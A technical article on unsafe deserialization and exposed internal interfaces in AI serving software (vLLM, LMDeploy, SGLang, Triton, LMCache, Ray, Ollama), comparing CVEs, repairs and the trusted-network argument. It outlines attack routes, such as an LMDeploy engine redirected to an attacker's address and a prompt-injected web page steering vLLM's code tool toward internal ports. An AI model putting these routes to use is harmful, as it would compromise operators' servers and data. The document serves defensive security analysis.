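Each ZeroMQ socket, or connection point, has a type that determines how messages flow. A PUSH socket sends messages and a PULL socket receives them. A PUB socket broadcasts to any number of SUB sockets, and an XPUB socket does the same and also lets the sender see who subscribes. Other types both send and receive, such as the ROUTER socket that NVIDIA's *core.inference.data_parallel_inference_coordinator* uses between clients and copies of a model.

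Either side of a connection can listen. A PUSH socket can open a port and wait for receivers to connect, or it can connect to a receiver that is waiting. A stranger who connects to an open PUSH port may receive data but can't send a malicious pickle through it. A PULL or SUB socket that connects to the wrong address can receive a malicious pickle even without an open port.

PyZMQ's recv_pyobj function, which receives Python objects, passes the bytes it reads straight to pickle. According to the documentation, calling it means trusting the sender with "full arbitrary code execution". Checking the resulting object's type is too late, because malicious code may already have run. PyZMQ's suggested safeguard is to check the sender before deserialization, with either CURVE (ZeroMQ's own encryption and authentication) or a signature made with a shared secret key.

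### Two ends of one vLLM connection

In spring 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed three flaws in its internal channels within about three weeks. The first two affected opposite ends of a connection used when vLLM ran on several machines. The primary machine opened an XPUB socket to broadcast information, and the secondary machines connected to it with SUB sockets.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), also listed as CVE-2025-30202, covers the socket that vLLM's primary machine used to broadcast data to the secondary machines. The primary machine bound this socket to all interfaces, so anyone who could reach its port could connect and receive the same broadcasts. vLLM opened the socket in every deployment with more than one machine but used it only when tensor parallelism spanned several of them. Operators who used only pipeline parallelism between machines therefore had an open port that vLLM didn't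 use.

Red Hat and vLLM disagree about how much the broadcasts revealed. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* warns that an eavesdropper could learn users' queries and other private data. The vLLM advisory traces the data through the source code and concludes that the socket carried only descriptions of arrays, which it calls "not useful to an attacker", while PyTorch carried the arrays themselves. The vLLM account is more convincing because it identifies what was sent, whereas Red Hat's page includes no such analysis and labels its scores preliminary.

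Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database both score the vLLM flaw 7.5, but Red Hat rates the loss of confidential data as high and the risk of an outage as none, while the database does the reverse. An outage was possible because an attacker could slow or block the broadcasts by opening many connections and never reading from them. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5. Because vLLM chose the port at random, operators of older versions couldn't block one known port and had to allow connections only from the other vLLM machines.

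The receiving end was more dangerous because the secondary machines unpickled whatever arrived, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), which covers CVE-2025-30165. An attacker couldn't exploit this just by connecting to the primary machine's open port, because that port only sent data out. They had to take over the primary machine or impersonate it, for example by redirecting traffic on the local network. The main danger was that a break-in on one machine could spread to the whole cluster.

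vLLM's developers decided not to fix this second flaw. It affected only V0, the older of vLLM's two engines, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when tensor parallelism spanned several machines. The developers considered that setup uncommon and the repair "fairly invasive", so they told anyone still using it to secure the network. That was a defensible decision, since operators could switch to the newer engine. But it left nothing to stop the spread if an attacker did get into the primary machine.

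The OSV record nevertheless lists the flaw as fixed in version 0.10.0. The record doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the most likely explanation is that the developers removed the old code rather than repaired it. An operator running the newer engine on 0.9.2 would wrongly conclude from the version range alone that the machine is vulnerable.

### An address setting that did not limit the listener

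The third vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-47277, was in PyNcclPipe, one of the old engine's experimental ways to transfer the KV cache. PyNcclPipe moved the cache between GPUs and sent control messages separately through the CPUs. It used a TCPStore to set up the path for control messages.

Operators could set an address with --kv-ip, which was meant to keep the service on a private network. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) explains that vLLM used this address only when connecting as a client, while the TCPStore server listened on all interfaces. Anyone who could reach the port on any of the machine's networks could run commands by sending a control message, which PyNcclPipe unpickled.

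vLLM's current guide gives 127.0.0.1 as the default for --kv-ip. If the default was the same in the affected versions, an operator who never changed it could have looked at the configuration, seen a loopback address, and wrongly concluded that no other machine could connect. Checking which ports the running program had actually opened would have revealed the mistake.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) credits three parties, including a Tencent security lab, with finding the flaw independently. PyTorch considered TCPStore's behaviour intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it in version 0.8.5 by forcing the server to bind to the configured address. PyTorch's documentation describes an option that allows such a workaround, in which a program binds a socket itself and passes it to TCPStore.

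The workaround changed who could connect, but the advisory mentions no change to the use of pickle, so other machines on the private network could presumably still send malicious messages. Choosing an interface also doesn't help an operator when there is only one. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) says that its own products run vLLM in containers with a single network interface. Red Hat tells customers to restrict traffic with network rules instead.

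The flaw has a score of 9.8 in the CVE record, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* gives it 7.5 and rates its impact as moderate. Red Hat argues that the service was never meant for untrusted networks, that few people used this configuration, and that an attacker would need a "misconfigured or poorly segmented" system. The configuration's rarity is a good reason for most operators not to worry, but it doesn't justify a lower base score, because CVSS scoring assumes the configuration an attack requires. The word "misconfigured" also seems unfair to an operator who followed the documentation and set --kv-ip to a private address. Red Hat's own bulletin lists relying on that setting as one of the conditions for being affected.

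| | Broadcast, sending end | Broadcast, receiving end | Cache transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | CVE-2025-30202 | CVE-2025-30165 | CVE-2025-47277 |
| Disclosed in 2025 | 29 April | 6 May | 20 May |
| Who listened | Primary machine, on all interfaces | Primary machine | The transfer service, on all interfaces |
| Who unpickled | Secondary machines | Secondary machines | The transfer service |
| What an attacker needed | Access to the port | Control of the primary machine, or a way to impersonate it | Access to the port |
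| Possible harm | Leaked internal data, slower or blocked broadcasts | Commands run on the secondary machines | Commands run on the server |
| Score in the advisory | 7.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Outcome | Fixed in 0.8.5 | Developers declined to fix it, range ends at 0.10.0 | Fixed in 0.8.5 |

Only the cache-transfer flaw let a stranger run commands just by connecting to an open port. A firewall that blocked all incoming connections except those to the API, as vLLM recommends, would have kept outsiders away from both ports that listened on all interfaces. The firewall would not have stopped an attacker who had already taken over the primary machine, because the secondary machines opened the connections to it.

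### LMDeploy: an engine that connects to the attacker

Attackers outside the network can also exploit a server that makes the connection itself. LMDeploy can run prefill and decode on separate engines, which exchange ZeroMQ messages about when to free parts of the KV cache. To link two engines, a caller sends LMDeploy's API an HTTP request containing the other engine's address. The intruder on Sysdig's decoy in April 2026 tried the function that breaks such a link.

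NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail* describes how the function that creates the link could give an attacker control of an engine:

1. The attacker sends the HTTP request and names an address under their own control. LMDeploy doesn't ask for a key unless the operator has set one.
2. The engine's PULL socket connects out to that address.
3. The attacker's machine sends a malicious pickle over the new connection.
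4. The engine unpickles it, which runs the attacker's code, and only then checks whether it received the right type of message.

The attacker starts at the API and never connects to an internal port, so blocking all incoming connections except those to the API would not stop the attack. As with remote model loading, the danger comes from what the attacker's own machine sends back.

The direction of the connection also caused confusion when the flaw was first reported. According to the security vendor HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, a researcher called AAtomical reported the unsafe use of pickle in a GitHub issue on 29 July 2026, and a later review of that issue corrected an error about the sockets. The engine's open port belonged to a PUSH socket, which only sends, so strangers couldn't use it to deliver a pickle. An operator who found that port in a scan and blocked it would have left the vulnerable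 route open.

VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists versions from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0 as affected and scores the flaw 9.3. Only servers configured to split prefill from decode were at risk. LMDeploy's developers released the fix on 19 August, three weeks after the GitHub issue. The engines now exchange JSON and check that each message has the expected form before using it. These messages only concern freeing parts of a cache, so the change is unlikely to slow the server noticeably.

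Operators who couldn't update could have required an API key. LMDeploy checks the key on calls to the linking functions, so this would have kept out callers without one, though a customer with a valid key could presumably still have called them. Operators could also have blocked step 2 by limiting the engines' outgoing connections to known machines.

HOL argues that adding ZeroMQ's own authentication wouldn't have been enough, because the engine would authenticate to whatever address the request named. That is true if the engine also accepts the other side's key from the caller, which lets the caller decide which machines the engine trusts. If the operator instead gave each engine a fixed list of its partners' keys in advance, the attacker's machine would fail the check.

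### Triton: internal memory behind a public API

In NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, the vulnerable internal channel was shared memory, an area of the machine's memory that several programs can open by name, rather than a network port. Triton's component for running Python models has a C++ part that receives requests and a separate process that runs the model. The two communicate through shared memory because it is faster than a network connection, and the traffic never passes through an outside firewall.

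In 2025, Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* described how a stranger could still reach that memory by combining flaws in the public API. To avoid copying large amounts of data, Triton let callers place their input in a shared memory area and give the server the area's name. But Triton didn't check whether the named area belonged to the caller or to Triton's own Python component.

The internal memory area's name contained a long random identifier, so an attacker was unlikely to guess it. But a very large request could trigger an error message that included the full name. The attacker could then register that name through the public API and use ordinary inference requests to read and change the internal memory.

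The memory also held the messages and data structures that the two processes used to coordinate. Wiz says that an attacker could corrupt these or insert false messages to take control of the server. It explained publicly how an attacker could access the internal memory but withheld the details of the takeover. The published scores are 7.5 for the leaked name, in OSV's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), and 8.1 for a flaw that lets an attacker write outside the intended memory, in Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319*.

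Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released version 25.07 with the fixes on 4 August. The following month, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025) recorded another flaw, in which an attacker who identified the Python component's shared memory could access and corrupt it. The record describes a possible outage rather than a takeover. It lists every version before 25.08 as affected, so operators who installed 25.07 because of Wiz's report needed another update.

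Closing ports would have helped only if it kept the attacker from reaching Triton's API. Blocking outgoing connections could have stopped the LMDeploy attack but not the Triton chain, which doesn't need them. Because a random name protects an internal memory area only until somebody learns it, Triton's developers had to make the public API refuse the names of those areas.

### Code that already runs inside the network

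An optional feature can also put an attacker's code within reach of a model server's internal ports. vLLM can give a model demonstration tools, including one that runs Python code written by the model. The code runs in a Docker container, which limits its access to the rest of the machine, but the vLLM project warns that the container has no network isolation by default. Depending on the machine's Docker settings, the code may be able to reach the local network, the cloud metadata service and PyTorch's internal ports.

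Somebody who can influence what the model writes, such as a user with a valid key or the author of a web page that the model reads, could try to use this. A connection from the container to an internal port on the same machine doesn't pass through an outward-facing firewall. The tools are off by default, and an operator who needs them can block the container's access to internal addresses or build a stricter sandbox, as vLLM recommends for production use.

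## How the same unsafe messaging code spread and how projects repaired it

vLLM and LMDeploy both passed ZeroMQ messages to pickle without checking who had sent them. In November 2025 Oligo Security, which had earlier found ShellTorch, reported this combination in six projects and named it ShadowMQ. The company argues that developers spread the flaw by copying each other's code. That explains some of the cases, but researchers have since found the same mistake in software with no known link to those projects.

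### ShadowMQ

Oligo Security first noticed the pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack used PyZMQ's recv_pyobj, which passes incoming bytes straight to pickle, on sockets that anyone on the network could reach without authentication. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. The news site The Hacker News lists severity scores from two sources for this flaw, CVE-2024-50050, one of 6.3 (medium) and one of 9.3 (critical).

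Oligo then searched other projects and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Oligo recorded working attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max.

The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also traces Modular's code to both vLLM and SGLang. It gives no similar evidence that vLLM or NVIDIA took code from Meta, so The Hacker News overstates the evidence when it calls the Llama flaw the root cause of the whole pattern. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, but another project may have written the same code earlier.

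Copied code can also be more dangerous in another project than in the original. In vLLM, the process that unpickled messages connected out to the primary machine, so a stranger couldn't send it a message directly. If another project used the same code behind a listening socket, anyone who could connect to it could run commands.

Oligo partly excuses the developers who used recv_pyobj, because documentation rarely warned them about it. PyZMQ's documentation now includes a warning. The Hacker News reports that PyZMQ's developers have addressed the issue, probably meaning that they added this warning, since the function still uses pickle.

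Oligo also reports finding thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by looking for the bytes that begin every ZeroMQ connection. This doesn't show how many of the sockets belonged to AI programs, since many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, or how many of the programs used pickle. Some of the sockets may only send data. Oligo says that some "clearly" belonged to production inference servers, but doesn't say how many or how it identified them. The count is still a reason to doubt that operators always keep such sockets on closed networks.

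### The flaws of 2026

The problem continued after Oligo's report. The table lists five flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026. In each, a program passed messages from an unauthenticated ZeroMQ socket to pickle.

| Flaw | Feature that has to be on | Where the socket listened | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3059 | Image and video generation | All interfaces | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-3060 | Separate encoder with ZeroMQ transfer | All interfaces | 0.5.10 |
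| SGLang, CVE-2026-14890 | Expert-parallel backup | An address other machines can reach | No fixed version confirmed |
| KTransformers, CVE-2026-26210 | balance_serve mode | All interfaces | In the source code by July 2026 |
| LMCache, CVE-2026-105192 | Multiprocess mode | Loopback by default, all interfaces in the project's Kubernetes example | 0.5.6 |

The simplest setup uses none of these features. For example, running a text model with ordinary settings opens none of the three SGLang sockets.

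### SGLang: several sockets, several repairs

Igor Stepansky reported the first two SGLang flaws on 4 February 2026. According to Orca Security, starting SGLang's image-generation server also starts a broker, a process that accepts jobs from other programs. SGLang had a setting for the broker's address, but the code didn't use it and listened on every network interface. vLLM's --kv-ip setting had failed in much the same way a year earlier. The other flaw was in a component that receives data from a separate encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into numbers. Different developers maintained that component, so Orca warned that the two fixes might arrive at different times.

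SGLang's maintainers answered neither Stepansky nor CERT/CC, so CERT/CC wrote a patch itself. The patch bound the broker to loopback by default and tried to read each message as msgpack, a compact format that carries much the same basic types as JSON. If that failed, the code fell back to pickle so that older components could keep working. Orca points out that a malicious pickle will always fail to parse as msgpack, so the code would still pass it to pickle. The loopback binding alone would have stopped remote attacks, which made the patch reasonable as a temporary measure. By 7 April CERT/CC was listing SGLang 0.5.10 as the version that fixed both flaws.

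That update left at least one other socket open to the same attack. Antiproof had found it in the same image-generation feature's scheduler, which decides when jobs run. This flaw, CVE-2026-7301, affected version 0.5.5 and later, and Antiproof knew of no patch when it published its findings in May. Unlike the broker, the scheduler used the operator's address setting, which defaults to loopback. But SGLang's installation guide set the address to 0.0.0.0 in every serving example, so people who followed it opened the socket to other machines.

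In July CERT/CC disclosed CVE-2026-14890, a vulnerability in SGLang's backup feature for mixture-of-experts models. By then the maintainers had begun moving SGLang's internal messages to msgpack, but the SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC setting still left pickle on by default. CERT/CC tells operators to change it to "false". On 1 November the security vendor HOL found no fixed version in the public records, which list everything up to 0.5.14 as affected. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* says a patch is available, but those records don't confirm it. Until the maintainers name a fixed version, it seems safest to leave the backup feature off or turn off the pickle setting.

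Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang calls pickle's loading function. One was in a script for replaying crash reports. If an operator used the script to open a file planted by an attacker, it would run the attacker's code (CVE-2026-3989). With that many calls, fixing each one only after somebody reports it is bound to be slow.

### KTransformers: a flaw with two records

KTransformers runs large models on machines with limited GPU memory. OSV's *KTransformers Unsafe Deserialization RCE via balance_serve* (2026) describes a scheduler socket in KTransformers' balance_serve mode and lists versions up to 0.5.3 as affected. VulnCheck's advisory of the same name credits Valentin Lobstein, who publishes as Chocapikk, with the discovery.

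Lobstein submitted a patch on 23 April 2026, the day OSV's record appeared. An automated reviewer, Google's Gemini Code Assist, found several faults in it:

- The patch replaced pickle with JSON, but the scheduler's messages contained objects that JSON can't represent. The code would have replaced them with placeholder text, and the scheduler would have failed.
- Unless the operator supplied a signing key, each process made up its own random one, so the processes would have rejected each other's messages.
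- The sender signed the whole message, while the receiver checked the signature against only part of it.

*Fix unsafe pickle deserialization in gRPC PolicyServer (CVE-2026-26210)* (Chocapikk, 2026) describes a patch that keeps pickle for the scheduler's objects but accepts only the types on a fixed list. The patch also binds the socket to loopback, signs messages and moves the KV cache data to safetensors. The faults in the first attempt show that a project can't expect to replace pickle in an afternoon.

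In July the CVE Program's *ktransformers Unauthenticated Pickle Deserialization RCE via ZMQ* (2026) recorded what appears to be the same socket again, as CVE-2026-63767. It credits George Chen, who also found LMDeploy's redirect flaw, and lists versions up to 0.6.3 as affected. A scanner that relied only on the April record would therefore pass version 0.6.1 as safe. The July record is also unclear about whether 0.6.3 is fixed. In OSV's copy, the version range gives 0.6.3 as fixed, but the list of affected versions includes 0.6.3 and a later update to it. Operators can tell whether they are protected by checking that the installed code contains the repair, commit def0f93.

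### LMCache: msgpack with a route to pickle

LMCache stores KV caches so that model servers such as vLLM can reuse them. In multiprocess mode, it runs as a separate server, and the model's workers use ZeroMQ to register with it and share cached data. The security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192 in LMCache on 7 October 2026 and scored it 9.8. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the flaw dates from version 0.3.9, released in October 2025.

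LMCache already used msgpack for these messages. But msgpack lets developers define their own extension types and supply the code that decodes them, and LMCache's decoder for one such type called pickle. The server decoded a message's contents before checking what kind of message it was, so an attacker only had to include that extension type in a message to trigger the pickle call.

CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang had a similar weakness, although its use of pickle was a deliberate fallback. In both cases the sender could make the decoder use pickle. A developer reviewing such code therefore has to check how the decoder handles every type a message can contain, because this is hard to tell from the name of the main format.

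LMCache's socket listens only on loopback by default, but the project's example for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, made it listen on every interface. The official containers also ran LMCache as root, so an attacker who got in would have full control of the container. JFrog advised operators to restrict the port to the local machine or a trusted cluster network, and warned that any machine a firewall let through could still run code.

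Reports that LMCache is unpatched are out of date. OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a partly machine-written summary of the project's 16 October advisory, says that version 0.5.6 removed pickle and accepts only types on an allowlist. The developers also changed the example to use the loopback address and stopped running the containers as root. They changed the message format too, so operators probably have to update the cache server and its workers together.

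OffSeq classifies the flaw as missing authentication (CWE-306) but doesn't list authentication among the changes. If the developers didn't add any, anyone who can reach the port may still be able to interfere with the cache. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user had posted six further reports about LMCache, including one alleging that strangers could read other customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the six when The Hacker News wrote about the reports.

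### Comparing the repairs

| Project | Repair | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | JSON instead of pickle | Strangers who reach the socket may still send false messages |
| LMDeploy | JSON, with a check of each message's form, in 0.16.0 | The same |
| Modular Max | msgpack instead of pickle, in 25.6 | The same |
| LMCache | msgpack with a list of permitted types, in 0.5.6 | The same |
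| TensorRT-LLM | A signature check, in 0.18.2 | Someone who steals the key may still be able to run code |
| vLLM | A newer engine as the default | Operators who stayed on the old engine kept the flaw |
| SGLang | Repairs to single sockets, and a gradual move to msgpack | Pickle was still on by default in July 2026 |
| KTransformers | A repair in the source code, by July 2026 | Operators have to check that their copy includes it |
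| Sarathi-Serve | None by November 2025 | The original flaw |

Switching to JSON or msgpack prevents messages from carrying executable code, as long as no type falls back to pickle. TensorRT-LLM instead signs its messages. The sender computes a signature from the message and a shared secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose signature doesn't match. This also blocks forged messages from anyone without the key, which changing the format can't do. But Oligo doesn't mention NVIDIA changing the format, and if the messages are still pickles, an attacker who obtains the key could send code that the receiver would run. Projects that have time to implement both would do best to use them together.

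vLLM does not appear to have fixed CVE-2025-30165 itself. Oligo lists the flaw as fixed by the change of engine, but The Hacker News says the flaw itself was not fixed, and vLLM's own advisory, reproduced in SecAlerts' *GHSA-9pcc-gvx5-r5wm* (2025), supports The Hacker News. Most operators were probably safe anyway, because the newer engine was already the default when the advisory appeared.

Modular's flaw also affected fewer people than its place in Oligo's list suggests. According to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*, an attack required a cache option that Modular had labelled experimental.

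Removing pickle doesn't protect an open internal port from other bugs. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, is written in C and C++ and has an optional server that spreads a model over several machines. Faisal (2026) reports in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that this server skipped a size check when a caller asked it to copy data into an empty array, so it wrote to memory it should not have touched. As with pickle, a stranger could crash the server or run code on it. VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-137567, with a severity score of 9.8 on 26 November 2026, two days after the developers released the fix in build b12658.

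### Why the mistake kept coming back

Copying is the best-documented cause, but it is documented only for SGLang and Modular. The accounts of the KTransformers and LMCache flaws don't mention copied files. LightLLM, another model server, is good evidence against copying as the general explanation. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) describes how, when LightLLM splits prefill from decode, its main node passes unauthenticated messages straight to pickle. The messages arrive over WebSockets, so LightLLM's developers can't simply have pasted in vLLM's ZeroMQ code.

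A shared design need could explain more of the cases. SGLang's encoder and backup features, LMCache's shared cache and LightLLM's split between prefill and decode all need a way to pass Python data between processes, and pickle is the quickest to program. vLLM's developers made the mistake more than once. GitLab's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) describes the use of pickle over open ZeroMQ sockets in vLLM's link to Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches, and notes that the flaw resembled one vLLM had already disclosed.

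Exchanging data was a better reason to use sockets than to use pickle. Meta, Modular and LMDeploy's developers all replaced pickle and kept the feature, so they had never strictly needed it. One exception is an SGLang option that lets callers send a Python function to adjust how the model picks its next word. Antiproof found that a stranger could use this option to run code (CVE-2026-7304). JSON can't carry a function, so a project that wants to offer this has to limit who may use it or replace it with a fixed set of choices.

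There is less evidence for the idea that research code ended up in production. It fits Sarathi-Serve, which is a research system, and Modular's experimental option, but it fits TensorRT-LLM poorly because that is a product of a large company with its own security staff. Oligo and Orca both say that fast-moving AI projects put performance ahead of security, which is plausible, but neither traces a particular flaw to an abandoned experiment.

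More people are looking for these flaws. Antiproof reported SGLang's broker flaw to the maintainers on 10 March 2026, one day before Orca published the same discovery. Two researchers reported the KTransformers socket within three months, and three parties had independently found vLLM's cache-transfer flaw in 2025. AI tools probably add to this. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how Wiz used the coding assistant Claude Code to search LiteLLM for places where user input could run as code, and found several problems. The maintainers of Valkey, a widely used data store, published seven security advisories in the first eight months of 2026, after five in the previous 21 months. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) attributes the increase to AI making bugs easier to find, and reports that three researchers reported the same bug to the project within two weeks.

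None of this shows that AI found the pickle flaws. A researcher hardly needs AI for that, because a plain text search will find every call to pickle in a project. More searching also can't explain why developers were still writing such code. LMCache's flaw appeared in October 2025 and SGLang's broker was added on 5 November 2025, a year after Meta fixed Llama Stack and about five months after vLLM's advisories became public.

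Convenience therefore seems the best general explanation. Copying was clearly a cause in two projects, and closer scrutiny seems to be why so many reports arrived in 2026. If convenience is the main cause, a project that only checks for copies of a known bad file will miss most of its own mistakes. Its developers need to look for every place where data from a network connection can reach pickle, including the decoders for rarely used message types.

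## Default settings and the trusted-network argument

Pickle on an internal socket does no harm as long as only trusted machines can send to it. Developers often rely on this when researchers report that an interface has no authentication. Their reply, the trusted-network argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. The developers built the software for a private network.
2. They state this in the documentation.
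3. The operator controls the network.
4. So if strangers can reach an open interface, the operator has made a deployment error, and the software has no vulnerability.

If the argument holds, there is nothing to patch and perhaps no CVE record, so a scanner has nothing to report to the operator. The first three steps depend on how people install and run the software.

### Ray and the flaw its developers dispute

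Ray runs Python programs across a cluster of machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. Users can submit programs, called jobs, through the Jobs API, which shares a port with Ray's web dashboard. In 2023 researchers reported five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, let anyone who could connect to the Jobs API run code, because the API had no authentication.

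Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company did not consider Ray's lack of authentication a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray is designed to run whatever code people send it. One of the four bugs that Anyscale did fix let a malformed web request run code through the dashboard, but anyone who could send that request could also have submitted the same code as an ordinary job. Anyscale therefore puts Ray's security boundary around the whole cluster and tells operators to keep untrusted machines outside it.

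The trusted-network argument is sound for people inside the boundary, because a colleague who is already allowed to run any program on the cluster gains nothing from a second way to run one. But it assumes that only such colleagues can reach the dashboard, and CVE-2023-48022 concerns cases where someone else can.

### Speed, ease of use and false confidence

PyTorch's developers left authorization out of their distributed features for speed, and vLLM's guide warns operators to consider any use of those features "insecure by default". Ray's reasons have more to do with ease of use. According to its security documentation, the dashboard, the Jobs API and a client for working on a remote cluster exist to improve the developer's experience. A researcher trying out an idea on a laptop gains little from a password. Authentication takes more work on a larger cluster, where an operator who manages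 the machines by hand has to copy one secret to all of them and to everyone who submits jobs.

Anyscale gave a different reason in 2023, saying it feared that users would put too much trust in a built-in check that provided only "the facade of security". The worry was reasonable, since an operator can set vLLM's API key and still leave /invocations open. But a check with known limits would have stopped strangers who connected to an open dashboard and submitted a job. Anyscale conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as an extra layer.

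TechTarget reported that the feature would arrive in version 2.11, which Anyscale expected to release in April 2024. It arrived about nineteen months late, in version 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025. In the announcement, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) called authentication "a missing layer" in Ray's security, which is hard to reconcile with the company's earlier view that its absence was not a bug.

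The new check also weakens the argument that authentication is too slow. It requires a token, a shared secret, on each request, including most of the traffic between Ray's own processes. Saglam gives no measurements of the slowdown, but Anyscale probably wouldn't plan to make the check the default if it slowed clusters much. This doesn't show that authentication would be fast enough for PyTorch, where exchanges between GPUs are much more frequent.

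### ShadowRay and the warning in the documentation

Bishop Fox, a security company, told Anyscale about three of the vulnerabilities on 28 August 2023. Anyscale responded in part by updating its documentation to warn users about exposing Ray without additional protection, but attacks may already have begun by then. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* dates the earliest sign of an attack to 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE record appeared. Some of the early victims therefore probably had no clear warning to follow.

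Oligo reported the campaign in March 2024. Attackers had submitted jobs through open dashboards, often to mine cryptocurrency. The compromised machines also held database passwords, SSH keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe, and the job history showed that the attackers had copied password hashes. Oligo describes thousands of compromised servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, but told TechTarget that it had observed around 500 exposed addresses. Both figures could be right, because one address may lead to a cluster of many machines. Oligo's valuation of the affected hardware at almost a billion dollars is less convincing, because it says only that the machines "might have been compromised" and quotes a price at the top of the range.

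Industry experts who discussed the problem with Oligo didn't know that the dashboard contained a Jobs API. An operator who thinks of a dashboard as a page of charts may well expose it, even after reading that Ray belongs on a private network. Oligo also criticises Ray's official Kubernetes guide for setting the dashboard's address to 0.0.0.0. The criticism is only partly fair, because a program in a cluster of containers has to listen beyond its own loopback address before other containers can use it. The setting doesn't put the dashboard on the internet unless somebody also opens a route from outside. But if an operator reuses it on a machine with a public address, it can expose the dashboard to the internet.

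The CVE system didn't make up for gaps in the documentation. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) is labeled "disputed" and repeats Anyscale's position. Many scanners ignore disputed records, according to Oligo, and at the time of its report OSV's database didn't include this one. NVD also classifies the weakness as server-side request forgery, although the description is of an attacker submitting a job directly. An operator who relied on that classification might restrict Ray's outgoing requests and leave the Jobs API open.

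*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes new groups of attackers using the same open API in 2025. One group used Ray's own scheduler to start its program on every machine in a cluster. It limited the program to about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be slower to notice, and it shut down rival groups' mining software. Ray worked as its developers intended, as Anyscale had argued, and the attackers took the victims' computing power without exploiting a coding flaw.

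Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The count comes from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and includes some decoy servers. A caption in the same article describes the growth as tenfold, which doesn't match those figures. The number of working clusters is therefore unclear, but there is no sign that two years of warnings reduced it.

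Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute such exposure to more than carelessness. They argue that developers of AI serving software often assume a trusted network and leave operators to isolate the servers, so exposure is predictable whenever an operator doesn't. This seems right for Ray. Carelessness may be the best explanation when a few operators make a mistake, but developers can foresee a mistake that thousands make and plan for it.

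### Who controls the network

The operator is often more than one person. Ray's documentation distinguishes the developers who write programs for Ray from the platform providers who run the machines and the network. A data scientist may start a cluster without controlling the firewall, and the team that runs the firewall may not know that the new program on port 8265 executes code. Each can reasonably think the other has dealt with the risk.

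Platform providers can close this gap by building isolation into the product. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* says that OpenShift AI 3.0, the company's platform for AI workloads, applies network restrictions to Ray clusters by default. For operators who run Ray on Kubernetes, Anyscale's *KubeRay v1.7* announces built-in support for network rules, automatic management of the certificates that machines use to identify each other, and role-based access. These features support the claim that the network is a sensible place for protection, but they also suggest that many operators needed help to provide it.

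Even a well-run private network may be a poor security boundary. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) notes that every machine and service inside Ray's boundary is in effect authorized to submit work to the cluster. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs from each other, so its developers tell operators who need isolation to run several clusters.

Operators may not know which ports they have to protect, either, as the TCPStore port that PyTorch opens underneath vLLM shows.

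### Ollama's safe default and its unsafe examples

Hammouchi and Lenzini use Ollama as a second example. They acknowledge that it listens on loopback by default, but write that its "documented multi-user configuration" uses 0.0.0.0, which makes network-wide exposure the recommended setup. Ollama's *FAQ* doesn't quite support this, because it has no instructions for multiple users and doesn't recommend exposing the server.

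The examples in Ollama's FAQ still lead operators to listen on all network interfaces. The entry on exposing Ollama to a network tells readers to change OLLAMA_HOST and refers them to a general section on settings, where the macOS and Linux examples both set the value to 0.0.0.0. An operator who wants to reach Ollama from one other computer at home will probably copy that value, although the machine's private address would expose it less. Neither entry mentions that the API has no authentication.

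The FAQ also shows how to put Ollama behind the nginx web server or connect it to the internet through ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel, two services that give a local program a public address. None of the three examples adds a login. In these setups Ollama still listens on 127.0.0.1, and the proxy or tunnel passes strangers' requests to it from the same machine. An operator who sees that binding address may conclude that the server is private.

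### Containers that bypass the firewall

*Ollama in Docker Compose with GPU and Persistent Model Storage* explains that Ollama's official container image overrides the loopback default by setting OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, so that published ports can reach the service. Loopback inside a container normally refers to the container itself, so a server that listened only there would be unreachable even from the host machine.

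The safety of the setup then depends on the port mapping. The command in Ollama's announcement of the image publishes port 11434 without naming an address, so Docker, the program that runs the container, accepts connections on all of the machine's interfaces. An operator who runs the official command on a rented server with a public address can expose the API without typing 0.0.0.0.

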